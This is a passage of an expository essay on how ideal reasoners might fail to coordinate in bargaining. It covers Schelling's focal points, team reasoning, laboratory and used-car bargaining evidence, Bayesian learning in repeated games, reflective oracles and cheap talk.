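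However, Torges does not think we can count on agents to deliberate in this way. Developers may train systems without selecting for this kind of reasoning, and a system may have a fixed commitment to one notion of fairness before it meets the other. Deliberation also works best when the agents can do it together. If our two negotiators think through the axioms separately, neither can check which ones the other has accepted before they write down their demands.

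## Focal points and what experiments with people show

People often coordinate better than our two negotiators. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described an informal test in which people divided $100 under the rules of the demand game. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50.

A preference for fairness could explain that answer, but in many of Schelling's questions no answer was fairer than another. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) recounts that many chose noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. When two people had to name the same side of a coin to win, 36 of 42 named heads.

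Schelling's explanation was that each player looks for a clue that the other will also recognise as the clue. In his words, "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". The clue may be a label, a landmark, a precedent or the order in which people usually say two words. Harsanyi and Selten exclude such details from their theory on principle.

Schelling thought that focal points also work when the players' interests conflict. Two army commanders who want to avoid a battle might both stop at a river, even if this leaves one of them with less land. The disadvantaged commander accepts the river because neither expects the other to stop anywhere else. Schelling tested a small conflict of this kind with another coin question. If both players named heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both named tails, the amounts were reversed. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose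 heads, as did 15 of the 22 in B's. A randomly drawn pair with one player from each group would match 58% of the time, compared with 48% in the game's mixed equilibrium.

### Why an ideal reasoner would choose what stands out

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected in *Rationality and Salience* (1989) that standing out is not in itself a reason to choose something. Suppose two perfect reasoners see three blue squares and one red one, and win a prize if they pick the same square, whichever it is. It is common knowledge that the red square stands out, but each player has a reason to pick it only if the other is likely to. Each can reason, "I would pick red if you would, and you would if I would", but this never gives either of them a reason to pick red. The chain of reasoning that supported a demand of 60 had the same structure.

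This is compatible with most people picking red. If people tend to pick what stands out, anyone who knows this and is playing with a person should pick red too. But the tendency is a fact about human psychology, which, according to the objection, perfect reasoners could not derive from their rationality.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden both replied by looking at how players describe their options. A player who notices colours can follow the rule "pick the red square", "pick a blue square" or "pick any square". If both players follow the same rule, they match with certainty under the red rule, one time in three under the blue rule and one time in four under the last. The red rule is therefore better for both. This turns a choice between identical squares into a choice between better and worse rules, but it doesn't explain why a rational player would follow the better rule.

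The Hi-Lo game isolates this last question. *Team Reasoning*, a survey of the theory that Sugden and Bacharach developed, introduces the game with the payoffs below.

| | Player 2 chooses Hi | Player 2 chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nearly everyone sees that both players should choose Hi. But Hi is a best response only for a player who thinks the other will choose it with probability at least 1/3. Both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, and in a third equilibrium each player chooses Hi with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3 of a unit. Common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out any of these equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten added payoff dominance as a principle of rationality, but this assumes the answer without explaining it.

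### Team reasoning

Sugden and Bacharach concluded that the players should ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" A player who asks the second question has to predict the other's choice before answering it. In this approach, called team reasoning, each player works out which combination of choices would be best for the group and does their part. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose Hi, so each chooses Hi. The regress does not arise because neither player has to start from a prediction. The same reasoning leads both players to the red square.

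Bacharach thought that whether a player reasons as a member of a team is a matter of psychology, because some situations lead people to identify with a group but rationality does not require them to. Sugden held that people have reason to act on team reasoning only if they are assured that the others will too. This brings back a version of Gilbert's problem, since each player's reason again depends on the other player. The problem matters little in Hi-Lo, where a one-in-three chance that the other will choose Hi is enough to justify choosing it. But in the original Stag Hunt, a hunter needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will hunt stag, and one who team-reasons alone gets nothing.

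Battle of the Sexes is harder, because "What should we do?" has two equally good answers. A team would reject the mixed equilibrium, but it would need a clue to choose between A and B. If both players noticed that A comes first in the alphabet, they could both choose A, and Player 2 would have to accept the smaller payoff. Schelling thought that "a rational player can discipline himself to accept the lesser share" when the clue favors the other player.

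Team reasoning also requires the players to agree about what is best for the group. When Player 2 could use at most 50 of the 100 units, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions divided the units differently. If each player thought a different solution was best for the group, both could do their part and still make incompatible demands.

In other explanations of focal points, each player still asks "What should I do?". In level-k and cognitive hierarchy theories, naive players choose whatever catches their eye, and more sophisticated players best-respond to less sophisticated ones. This may describe people well, but players who have common knowledge of rationality know that there are no naive players for this reasoning to start from. Each player might instead treat the other's choice as random, with both options equally likely. Hi then has an expected payoff of 1 and Lo has 1/2, so players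 have a reason to choose Hi, but they still have no reason to prefer heads to tails or red to blue.

### Coordination without conflict

Experiments with people cannot directly show what perfect reasoners would do. People may coordinate because they share languages, calendars and customs, and they may fail because of mistakes that perfect reasoners would not make. The most useful experiments here therefore compare how people play games with the same payoffs, because if they play them differently, something outside the payoffs must have made the difference.

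In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden put the same open questions to two groups of students. The 88 "pickers" could give any answer, while the 90 "coordinators" tried to match an unknown partner. Asked for a boy's name, 9% of the pickers and 50% of the coordinators wrote "John". Asked for a flower, 35% of the pickers and 67% of the coordinators wrote "rose". The coordinators were not just writing down their own favourites. When asked for a number, the pickers most often chose 7 (11% of them), but 40% of the coordinators chose 1.

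The researchers measured success with a coordination index, which is the probability that two different people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If N people answer and m of them give a particular answer, the index is the sum of m(m − 1) over all the answers, divided by N(N − 1). For example, if 6 of 10 people write "rose", 3 write "tulip" and 1 writes "lily", the index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.4. For Schelling's 42 coin-callers, it is about 0.75. Among the students, two coordinators would both answer "John" about 25% of the time, but two pickers would do so less than 1% of the time.

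In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) studied how people do this in two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Some participants picked an option, some guessed what others had picked, and some tried to coordinate with a partner. Suppose the options are three beach resorts and an inland town. If coordinators are best-responding to what others would naturally pick, they should choose a popular resort. If they are looking for a rule that would work for both partners, they should choose the town, because it is the odd one out.

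One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) later reported results from games designed to separate team reasoning from best responses to random play. The results were inconsistent with the second explanation.

Payoffs can also distinguish the theories. Suppose two players are paid only if they choose the same one of three unlabelled options, which are worth 10, 10 and 9 to each of them. A player who reasons naively will choose a 10, but two such players will match only half the time and get 5 on average. Team reasoners see that the 9 is the only option they can both identify, so they choose it and get 9 for certain. According to *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), experiments of this type suggest that most people can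 reason in either way, and that small details of the game affect which they use. Two people could therefore fail to coordinate because they reason differently, even if both notice the same clues.

### When one player gets less

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether a label still helps players coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. Each player chose between two divisions of money, labelled X and Y, and was paid only if both chose the same one. When both divisions paid each player $5, X stood out and most people chose it. In the other games, each division paid one player $5 and the other slightly or much more, and X and Y favoured different players. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report the figures below. The last column gives the matching rate in each game's mixed equilibrium,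 for comparison.

| Payoffs if the players match | Share choosing X | Expected matching rate | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs made people match less often than if they had tossed coins. Players in the $5.10 game tended to choose the division that favoured the other person, so greed does not explain the result. Two players who each defer to the other fail to match, as do two who each favour themselves. When the difference was larger, most players in both positions chose the division that favoured themselves.

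Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes by repeating the games with all payoffs divided by ten or tripled. They found that higher stakes made people choose the salient label more often when the payoffs were equal, but found no such effect when they were unequal. Matching rates in the unequal games stayed close to those in the mixed equilibrium, so perfect reasoners playing that equilibrium would have done no better, although the participants were not necessarily randomising deliberately.

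Labels such as X and Y have little to do with who should get what. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) used a more relevant clue, which was how close an object is to each player. Two players saw a grid with a "base" for each of them and discs worth various amounts of money. Each player secretly claimed some discs, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games, each base had one disc close to it. In others, with the same payoffs, neither disc was closer to one base than to the other. The table shows the share of the available money that players could expect to get in the games with two discs.

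| Values of the discs | No disc closer to either player | One disc close to each player | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 47% | 84% | 50% |
| £6 and £5 | 49% | 65% | 50% |
| £8 and £3 | 46% | 51% | 40% |
| £10 and £1 | 35% | 37% | 17% |

Closeness made a large difference when the discs were equal, a smaller one when they were worth £6 and £5, and no significant difference when they were worth £10 and £1. Schelling was right that a clue with no effect on the payoffs can help people bargain, but the clue had less effect when following it cost one side more. Closeness may have worked better than X and Y because people associate nearness with ownership. The clue would not help perfect reasoners who lacked that association.

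Isoni and colleagues designed the "pizza night" game to test whether people fail to coordinate because they dislike unequal payoffs or because they want different outcomes. In this game, the same player gets the larger payoff wherever the two meet, so neither player cares which equilibrium they reach. People coordinated better than in Battle of the Sexes, even when one got 17 and the other only 4, but less well than with equal payoffs. Conflict of interest therefore reduced coordination more than inequality did.

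A clue can also single out a player. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1993), described in the review by Isoni and colleagues, pairs played Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 600 and 200. They reached Row's preferred equilibrium 19% of the time. In another version, Row could take 100 points for each player instead of playing. This option was worse for Row than either equilibrium, so declining it revealed nothing about Row's plans. The figure still rose to 63%. It rose to 62% when Row chose first, even though Column could not see the choice. Under Harsanyi and Selten's postulates, neither change should have affected the result.

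Some player labels are less helpful. Holm (2000) told Swedish participants whether they were playing with a man or a woman, and both men and women held out for their preferred equilibrium more often against women. This helped mixed pairs coordinate but made two women more likely to clash. Jackson and Xing (2014) found that players in India were more likely than players in the United States to follow a label pointing to an unequal division, while the Americans responded more to one pointing to an equal division. A label that works within each population could therefore mislead a pair drawn from both.

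In a 2025 experiment with 100 participants, *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* changed the rule for the discs. A disc that both players claimed was still lost, but each player kept the discs that only they had claimed. Claiming every disc is then never worse for a player than claiming fewer. But if the other player claims exactly half, claiming everything earns no more than claiming the remaining half, and it leaves the other player with nothing. If both claim everything, both get nothing, and both would do better in the equilibrium where each claims a different half.

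Between 35% and 63% of players claimed everything, depending on the game. At those rates, both players would do so in roughly 12% to 40% of random pairs. Most of the others claimed a share that would have divided the discs as equally as possible without waste. Team reasoning predicts this choice, which best-response reasoning does not easily explain. The players who claimed everything made no mistake about the payoffs, but if two of them were paired, their individually safe choice cost them the whole sum.

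### Competing focal points and past experience

Several divisions may stand out at once. In 1992, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden gave each player four cards and had pairs play the demand game for £10, which was available only if the pair pooled their cards to make four aces. When each player had two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one player had three aces and the other had one, it also made sense to split the money in proportion to their aces, £7.50–£2.50. About half of the players in each position still demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded only £2.50, while 12% of those with three demanded £7.50 and 24% demanded £6.

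The aces didn't change what any pair of demands would pay, but they made clashes more likely. If we paired players who had three aces at random with players who had one, at least 17% of pairs would get nothing, because one player would demand £6 or £7.50 and the other £5. Each demand matches a reasonable principle or a compromise between two such principles, as with the two bargaining solutions.

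Alvin Roth and colleagues found a similar conflict in games where players divided 100 lottery tickets. Suppose one player would win $10 and the other $40. Splitting the tickets equally gives them the same chance of winning, while giving 80 to the player with the $10 prize gives them equal expected winnings of $8. The Nash solution is 50–50 whatever the prizes are, because each player's payoff depends only on their chance of winning. But when both players knew both prizes, their agreements often moved towards equal expected winnings. When the player with the smaller prize did not know the other's prize, agreements tended towards 50–50.

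Roth and Françoise Schoumaker (1983) showed that experience could determine which of these principles people followed. Participants first bargained, without knowing it, against programmed opponents that held out for a particular division. When they later bargained with each other, they tended to stick to the division they had learned to expect. The payoffs were the same for everyone, so the differences in how they divided them came from the players' histories, as with the buyer and the seller from towns with different customs. Even experience unrelated to the bargaining may help. *Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* (2025) reports that prior interaction alone made people more likely to use team reasoning to settle a conflict.

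A shared history does not always produce a shared convention, though. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) models a large population in which newcomers observe some past choices and best-respond to them. Suppose that matching on A pays 1.2, matching on B pays 1, and failing to match pays nothing. Suppose also that 60% of newcomers see two past choices each, while the other 40% see a great many. Those who see two choose A whenever at least one of the two was A. The others choose A only if more than about 45% of the population does.

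This population can settle at one-third choosing A and two-thirds choosing B. Randomly matched pairs then fail to coordinate 44% of the time. The newcomers with two observations rely on too little evidence, so the failure is partly due to misperception. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that such a state cannot be stable if everyone sees the same number of choices.

### Groups that settle on the worst equilibrium

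People can also end up in a bad equilibrium even when they all agree which one is best. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose a number from 1 to 7. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student would earn $1.30 if everyone chose 7, but only 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same number is an equilibrium.

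In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7. The lowest number soon fell to 1 in every group, and by the tenth round, 72% of the students chose 1. Like two hunters who both hunt hare, they coordinated, but they missed the best equilibrium because each student's earnings depended on the choice of the most cautious person in the group.

This caution seems reasonable. Choosing 7 instead of 6 earns 10 cents more if everyone else chooses 7 and 10 cents less otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above 50%. With 14 other people choosing independently, each would have to be more than 95% likely to choose 7. With one other person, anything above 50% is enough, and most pairs who played together repeatedly did reach 7. A perfect reasoner with the same doubts would also avoid 7, so the failure in large groups does not depend on poor reasoning. However,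 the experiment does not show that perfect reasoners would have those doubts.

### Failed deals in the used-car trade

Laboratory games last a few minutes and involve small sums, but experienced professionals also often fail to reach a deal. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations at wholesale used-car auctions in the United States, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum price, the buyer and the seller can exchange offers. About 35% of these negotiations fail.

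Some negotiations should fail, because the seller values the car more than the buyer does. But Larsen estimated from the bids and the sellers' responses that in 17% to 24% of all negotiations, the buyer valued the car more and the two still did not trade. These cases make up more than half of the failures. Trading in them would have produced 17% to 23% of the possible gains from trade for cars sold by dealers, and 12% to 20% for cars sold by large institutions.

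Private information is an obvious possible explanation, since neither side knows what the car is worth to the other. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under such conditions, no voluntary procedure can produce every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. But Larsen found that private information would cause a loss of only about $9 to $59 per negotiation under the best possible procedure. For cars sold by dealers, actual bargaining lost $377 to $1,123 more than that procedure would.

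Larsen suggests several possible reasons for the larger loss. Bargaining with private information on both sides has many equilibria, and the traders may be playing an especially wasteful one. Exchanging offers may also be an inefficient procedure whichever equilibrium they play, or the ideal procedure may need rules too complicated for real traders to use. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, so we cannot say how much of the loss comes from equilibrium selection. They do show that even professionals who can make repeated offers can waste far more than their private information makes unavoidable.

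## Whether perfect reasoners could predict or learn each other's choices

Perhaps perfect reasoners would not need a selection theory or a focal point, because with unlimited computing power and a full description of the other negotiator, each might be able to calculate what the other will demand.

Suppose each negotiator correctly predicts the other's demand and claims whatever is left. Unlike an eclipse, each demand then depends on a prediction. Because every exact division is an equilibrium, they could settle on 60–40, 50–50 or 1–99, and both predictions would be correct in each case. Correct predictions rule out incompatible demands, but they don't determine which division the players will predict.

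The problem comes from having several equilibria. Matching pennies has only one, so players who know the payoffs can work out what to predict.

Predicting by simulation is also circular. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe two players who each try to predict the other by running the other's program. Player 1 simulates Player 2, who is simulating Player 1, and so on, so neither ever reaches an answer.

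The economist Ken Binmore studied a related problem, which Nachbar (1996) summarises in the working paper *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. A player chooses a decision procedure that takes a description of the opponent's procedure and returns an action. Even for games with pure equilibria, there may be no procedure that always returns the best response. Another economist, Canning, showed that for many games the problem disappears if players use only procedures from a suitable family, each of which does well against the others. But these families have equilibrium selection rules built in, so two players whose procedures came from different families could still make incompatible demands.

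### Learning from repeated play

Players who cannot deduce each other's choices might still learn them by playing many times. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever. A strategy in this setting is a plan for the whole repeated game, which may depend on all earlier play. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and maximises their own expected payoff, giving later rounds less weight.

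Kalai and Lehrer proved that if players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually chosen, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Beliefs are compatible if each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the others' true strategies, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. The players need to know their own payoffs but not each other's.

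Suppose the negotiators divide a new 100 units in every round. Player 2 is stubborn and always demands 60, but Player 1 assigns this only a 1% probability. Player 1 is 99% confident that Player 2 is flexible, demanding 40 with probability 0.8 and 60 with probability 0.2 in each round.

Player 1 starts by demanding 60, and both get nothing. A stubborn player is five times as likely as a flexible one to demand 60, so each time Player 2 demands 60, the odds that Player 2 is stubborn are multiplied by five. After two rounds, Player 1 thinks there is about a 20% chance that Player 2 is stubborn. The chance that Player 2 will demand 40 next is then about 64%, below the two-thirds needed to justify demanding 60. Player 1 therefore demands 40 from the third round on, and the players divide the full amount every time.

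Player 2 may be perfectly rational too. Always demanding 60 is Player 2's best plan if Player 2 knows how Player 1 will respond and values a unit in the next round at more than 82% of a unit now.

The players lost 200 units before reaching an equilibrium. Player 2 got the larger share only because of the players' initial beliefs. With those beliefs reversed, Player 1 would have got it. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees neither a quick result nor a good one. For example, two hunters who settle on hunting hare in every round also satisfy its conclusion.

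The theorem doesn't apply if there is no grain of truth. Suppose neither player is stubborn and both start with Player 1's beliefs. Both demand 60 in the first two rounds and 40 in the third. Each now knows that the other is not stubborn, which leaves only the flexible hypothesis. They both go back to demanding 60 and clash in every round from then on. Both players follow Bayes' rule and maximise their expected payoff throughout, but neither assigns any probability to the strategy the other is using.

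A real negotiator who saw a thousand demands of 60 in a row would stop believing that the other was flexible and had drawn 60 each time by chance. But Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses that the player already considered possible. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, says that Bayesian players without a grain of truth are liable to "spend eternity in disequilibrium". Norman also points out that the grain of truth condition is essentially a weaker form of the coordination in beliefs that Nash equilibrium requires. The theorem therefore assumes some of the agreement that learning was meant to explain.

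### Considering more strategies

Nachbar (1997) found that players can fail to predict each other's choices even when they consider a wider range of strategies and have complete information. He shows that in many repeated games, if players have sufficiently diverse beliefs and choose optimally, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

Nachbar illustrates the problem with repeated matching pennies. Each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin in every round, and gives each possibility some probability. A player with these beliefs could learn to predict any of the three strategies. But none of the three is a best response to these beliefs, because a player does better by learning from the other's choices and responding to them.

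Suppose both players do this, and both show heads in the first round. In the second, Player 1 wants to match and shows heads again, while Player 2 wants to differ and switches to tails. Player 1 has now seen both faces and concludes that Player 2 must be tossing a coin. Player 1 therefore expects heads and tails to do equally well, and may keep showing heads. Player 2 keeps showing tails, and Player 1 loses every round after the first while believing that each loss is bad luck.

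The same thing can happen when both players want to match. If Player 1 starts with heads and Player 2 with tails, each switches to match the other, and they mismatch again. Each then concludes that the other is tossing a coin, and they may go on mismatching forever. Whether they do depends on how they choose between options that seem equally good, and Nachbar claims only that we cannot rule it out.

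Letting the players consider more strategies doesn't solve the problem as long as the set they consider is what Nachbar calls neutral. Roughly, this means the set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike, and includes simple variants of any strategy in it. For any non-random strategy Player 1 might use, some opposing strategy gives Player 1 a low payoff in every round. If Player 1 considers this opposing strategy possible and can learn to predict it, Player 1 would do better to change course after seeing enough of it, so the original strategy was not optimal. The best response is always more complicated than the strategies under consideration, and adding more complicated strategies makes the best response more complicated too.

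Nachbar's theorem applies to matching pennies and Battle of the Sexes no matter how patient the players are. If the players care little enough about the future, it also applies to the demand game and every other game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than any alternative.

This can happen even if players consider infinitely many strategies, as in a method called fictitious play. Each player assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and estimates it from past rounds. Suppose both want to match, but Player 1 initially leans slightly towards expecting heads and Player 2 towards expecting tails. Player 1 shows heads and Player 2 shows tails. If their initial leanings carried less weight than one observation, both now expect the opposite face and switch. They mismatch again and keep switching, so they never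 match. Each player's estimate approaches 50%, as in the mixed equilibrium, but two players using that equilibrium would match half the time. Neither player learns the obvious alternating pattern, because both assume that the other's probability of showing heads is fixed.

Norman argues that Nachbar sets too strict a requirement for learning. The opposing strategy in Nachbar's argument often hurts the player who uses it as well. In a coordination game, for example, a player who deliberately mismatches forever gets a low payoff. Players who optimise and have learned to predict each other would not do this, so they only need to be able to predict play that results from optimal choices.

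With this weaker requirement, Norman shows that players can learn to coordinate in many games that Nachbar's result covers. In one example, players know that both strategies depend only on a limited number of recent rounds, and they spread their beliefs evenly over all such strategies. Near-optimal strategies can then lead them to randomise until their choices match, and then keep repeating those choices. The difficulty remains for games such as matching pennies, in which players must randomise in equilibrium. Norman's result makes learning more plausible in coordination games, but still depends on players starting with suitable beliefs.

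### When players do not know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) reached a stronger negative conclusion for players who do not know each other's payoffs. In their example, A and B play matching pennies every day for small prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize.

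Suppose A, who wants to match, predicts that B will show tails, and so plans to show tails. If B is also good at predicting, B will expect this and show heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only when both options have exactly the same expected value. For instance, if B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if B's enjoyment of the four prizes satisfies an exact equation. If tastes can vary continuously, the probability of this is zero.

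Foster and Young prove that in games of this kind, when uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, at least one player will almost certainly never learn to predict the other. This is true whatever method the players use to learn from past actions, and however much weight they give to the future.

The result does not apply to our negotiators, who know each other's payoffs. The main theorem also concerns nearly zero-sum games, where failing to reach equilibrium does not waste a large shared benefit. So the theorem is evidence against the claim that sufficiently good reasoners can always learn to predict each other, but it doesn't show that they would fail to divide 100 units.

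### Reflective oracles

Another approach gives the players a device that lets them reason about each other without endless simulation. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced such a device, a hypothetical machine called a reflective oracle. It answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program will output 'heads' greater than 50%?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than the stated number and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

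This last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs whichever the oracle says is less likely. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability of heads is exactly 50%, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to construct a large class of strategies with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues extended this work in 2025. The class contains every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out, as well as the best responses of Bayesian players who consider every strategy in the class possible. If all the players have such beliefs and share an oracle, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game.

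This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem assumes that players who consider a randomised strategy also consider a suitable non-random version of it, and the class built with the oracle does not meet this condition. Foster and Young's argument depends on exact ties between options having zero probability, but the oracle can affect expected values so that such ties occur.

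When players do not know what game they are in, even a grain of truth may not be enough. A Bayesian player may never try an option that looks too dangerous, and so never learn that it is safe. Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Players who do this converge to an approximate equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that they may end up always defecting in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on their initial beliefs and on chance.

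The choice of oracle can determine the equilibrium. Suppose the negotiators play once and can demand only 40 or 60. Each uses a program that queries the oracle about whether the probability that the other program will demand 40 is greater than two-thirds. The program demands 60 if the answer is yes and 40 if it is no. An oracle can answer consistently in three ways.

| Answer to Player 1 | Answer to Player 2 | Result |
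|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Player 1 demands 60 and Player 2 demands 40 |
| No | Yes | Player 1 demands 40 and Player 2 demands 60 |
| Yes one time in three | Yes one time in three | Both demand 60 in one game out of nine |

Only the oracle differs between rows. If Player 1's oracle answers as in the first row and Player 2's as in the second, both players receive "yes" and demand 60. If the two programs are identical, and so make the same query, a shared oracle has to treat them alike. Only the last row is then possible, and the players may still clash.

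A shared oracle therefore serves much the same purpose as a custom or a mediator. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' circular beliefs. They acknowledge that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They also show that a computer can approximate some reflective oracles, though there is no way to know how close the approximation is at a given time. This makes the idea somewhat more realistic, but it does not explain why two strangers would approximate the same oracle.

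### Repetition adds more equilibria

Repeating a game gives players more chances to learn but also more equilibria to choose from. One example is a version of Chicken in which the players gain different amounts from getting their way.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −0.5, 3 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 4, −2 | −5, −5 |

This game has two pure equilibria when played once, like ordinary Chicken. Results known as folk theorems show that it has far more when the players repeat it forever and care enough about the future. Player 1 can guarantee at least −0.5 per round by always swerving, and Player 2 can guarantee at least −2. Any achievable pair of average payoffs above these amounts can arise in an equilibrium. The players follow a sequence of moves that produces those averages, and if one departs from it, the other punishes them by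 going straight for many rounds.

Several of these equilibria seem fair. The players could take turns swerving, which gives Player 1 an average of 1.75 and Player 2 an average of 0.5. Or they could equalise their payoffs by having Player 1 swerve in 12 of every 19 rounds and Player 2 in the other 7, which gives each about 1.16. Player 1 prefers taking turns, and Player 2 prefers equal payoffs.

If Player 1 takes turns while Player 2 follows the schedule for equal payoffs, and both ignore crashes, they crash in 12 of every 38 rounds and both swerve in another 7. Each averages −1, but would average at least 0.5 if both followed the same rule. If they instead treat each crash as a violation and punish it by going straight, they will crash even more often.

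The players would presumably notice that their schedules conflicted, and one could adopt the other's. But each would prefer the other to adapt, so they would then have to bargain over who should.

Caring about the future can make this worse. Suppose the negotiators can demand only 40 or 60, and once their demands add up to 100, they repeat them in every later round. The first to get 60 therefore keeps getting it. In one equilibrium, both demand 40 with the same probability K in every round until they settle. A negotiator who always demands 40 gets 40 in every round, so the equilibrium must be worth an average of 40 per round to each of them.

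Let d be the value of a unit in the next round compared with a unit now. A player who demands 60 gets 60 from then on with probability K. Otherwise, they get nothing in this round and are back where they started, which is worth 40d. The player is indifferent when 60K + 40d(1 − K) = 40, so K = 2(1 − d)/(3 − 2d).

| Value of a unit next round | Probability of demanding 40 | Chance that both demand 60 in an unsettled round |
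|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 69% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 96% |

Players who care more about the future hold out longer, because the larger share is worth more to them. They clash more often before settling, and neither expects more than the 40 per round they could get by giving way immediately. There are better equilibria, such as taking turns at demanding 60, which gives patient players about 50 each per round. But the players have to coordinate on one of these, and repeating the game does not determine which one.

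### When there is only one round

All the convergence results describe what happens eventually. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that predictions will become accurate after some point, but it sets no general limit on how many rounds this takes. If the first clash destroys a player or everything the players were trying to divide, they never reach that point.

They may still be able to learn something beforehand, and could do so by studying how similar negotiators have behaved or by practising on smaller disputes. This helps if the evidence is a good guide to how the other will behave this time. It may not be if the stakes are much higher or the situation is new. The buyer and the seller from different towns had plenty of evidence, but it misled them.

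In the example with the stubborn player, a 1% initial probability of stubbornness was enough for Player 1 to learn in the repeated game, because two failed rounds raised it to 20%. In a single game, Player 1 would demand 60 and get nothing. Player 1 would have demanded 40 in the first round only if the initial probability had been at least 17%.

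## What talk, commitment and readable programs can guarantee

The two negotiators write their demands without speaking, though most real bargainers can talk first. If these two could, one might propose that they demand 50 each, and the other might agree. The agreement would not be binding, but each would then expect the other to demand 50, and demanding 50 is the best response to that.

### Talk that binds nobody

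Game theorists call conversation cheap talk when it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that people sometimes have reason to believe it, but that it does not always lead players to an efficient equilibrium. In their first example, a job applicant prefers a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. The employer also wants her in the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie about her ability.

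But it is also an equilibrium for the employer to ignore whatever she says. She might as well talk nonsense then, and if she does, the employer is right to ignore her. Every game with cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium of this kind. Farrell and Rabin consider this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Their argument seems right about people, but it relies on a convention, as focal points do. Two perfect reasoners cannot infer from the payoffs that "I will demand 50" means what it usually means.

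A listener who understands the words must still decide whether to believe them. *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes a disagreement about when a stated plan is credible. Farrell suggested that players should believe a plan if it is self-committing, meaning that the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. Aumann argued that it must also be self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. In the original Stag Hunt, "I will hunt stag" passes Farrell's test but fails Aumann's, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare would also want the other to believe it. He gets 3 if the other hunts stag and only 2 otherwise.

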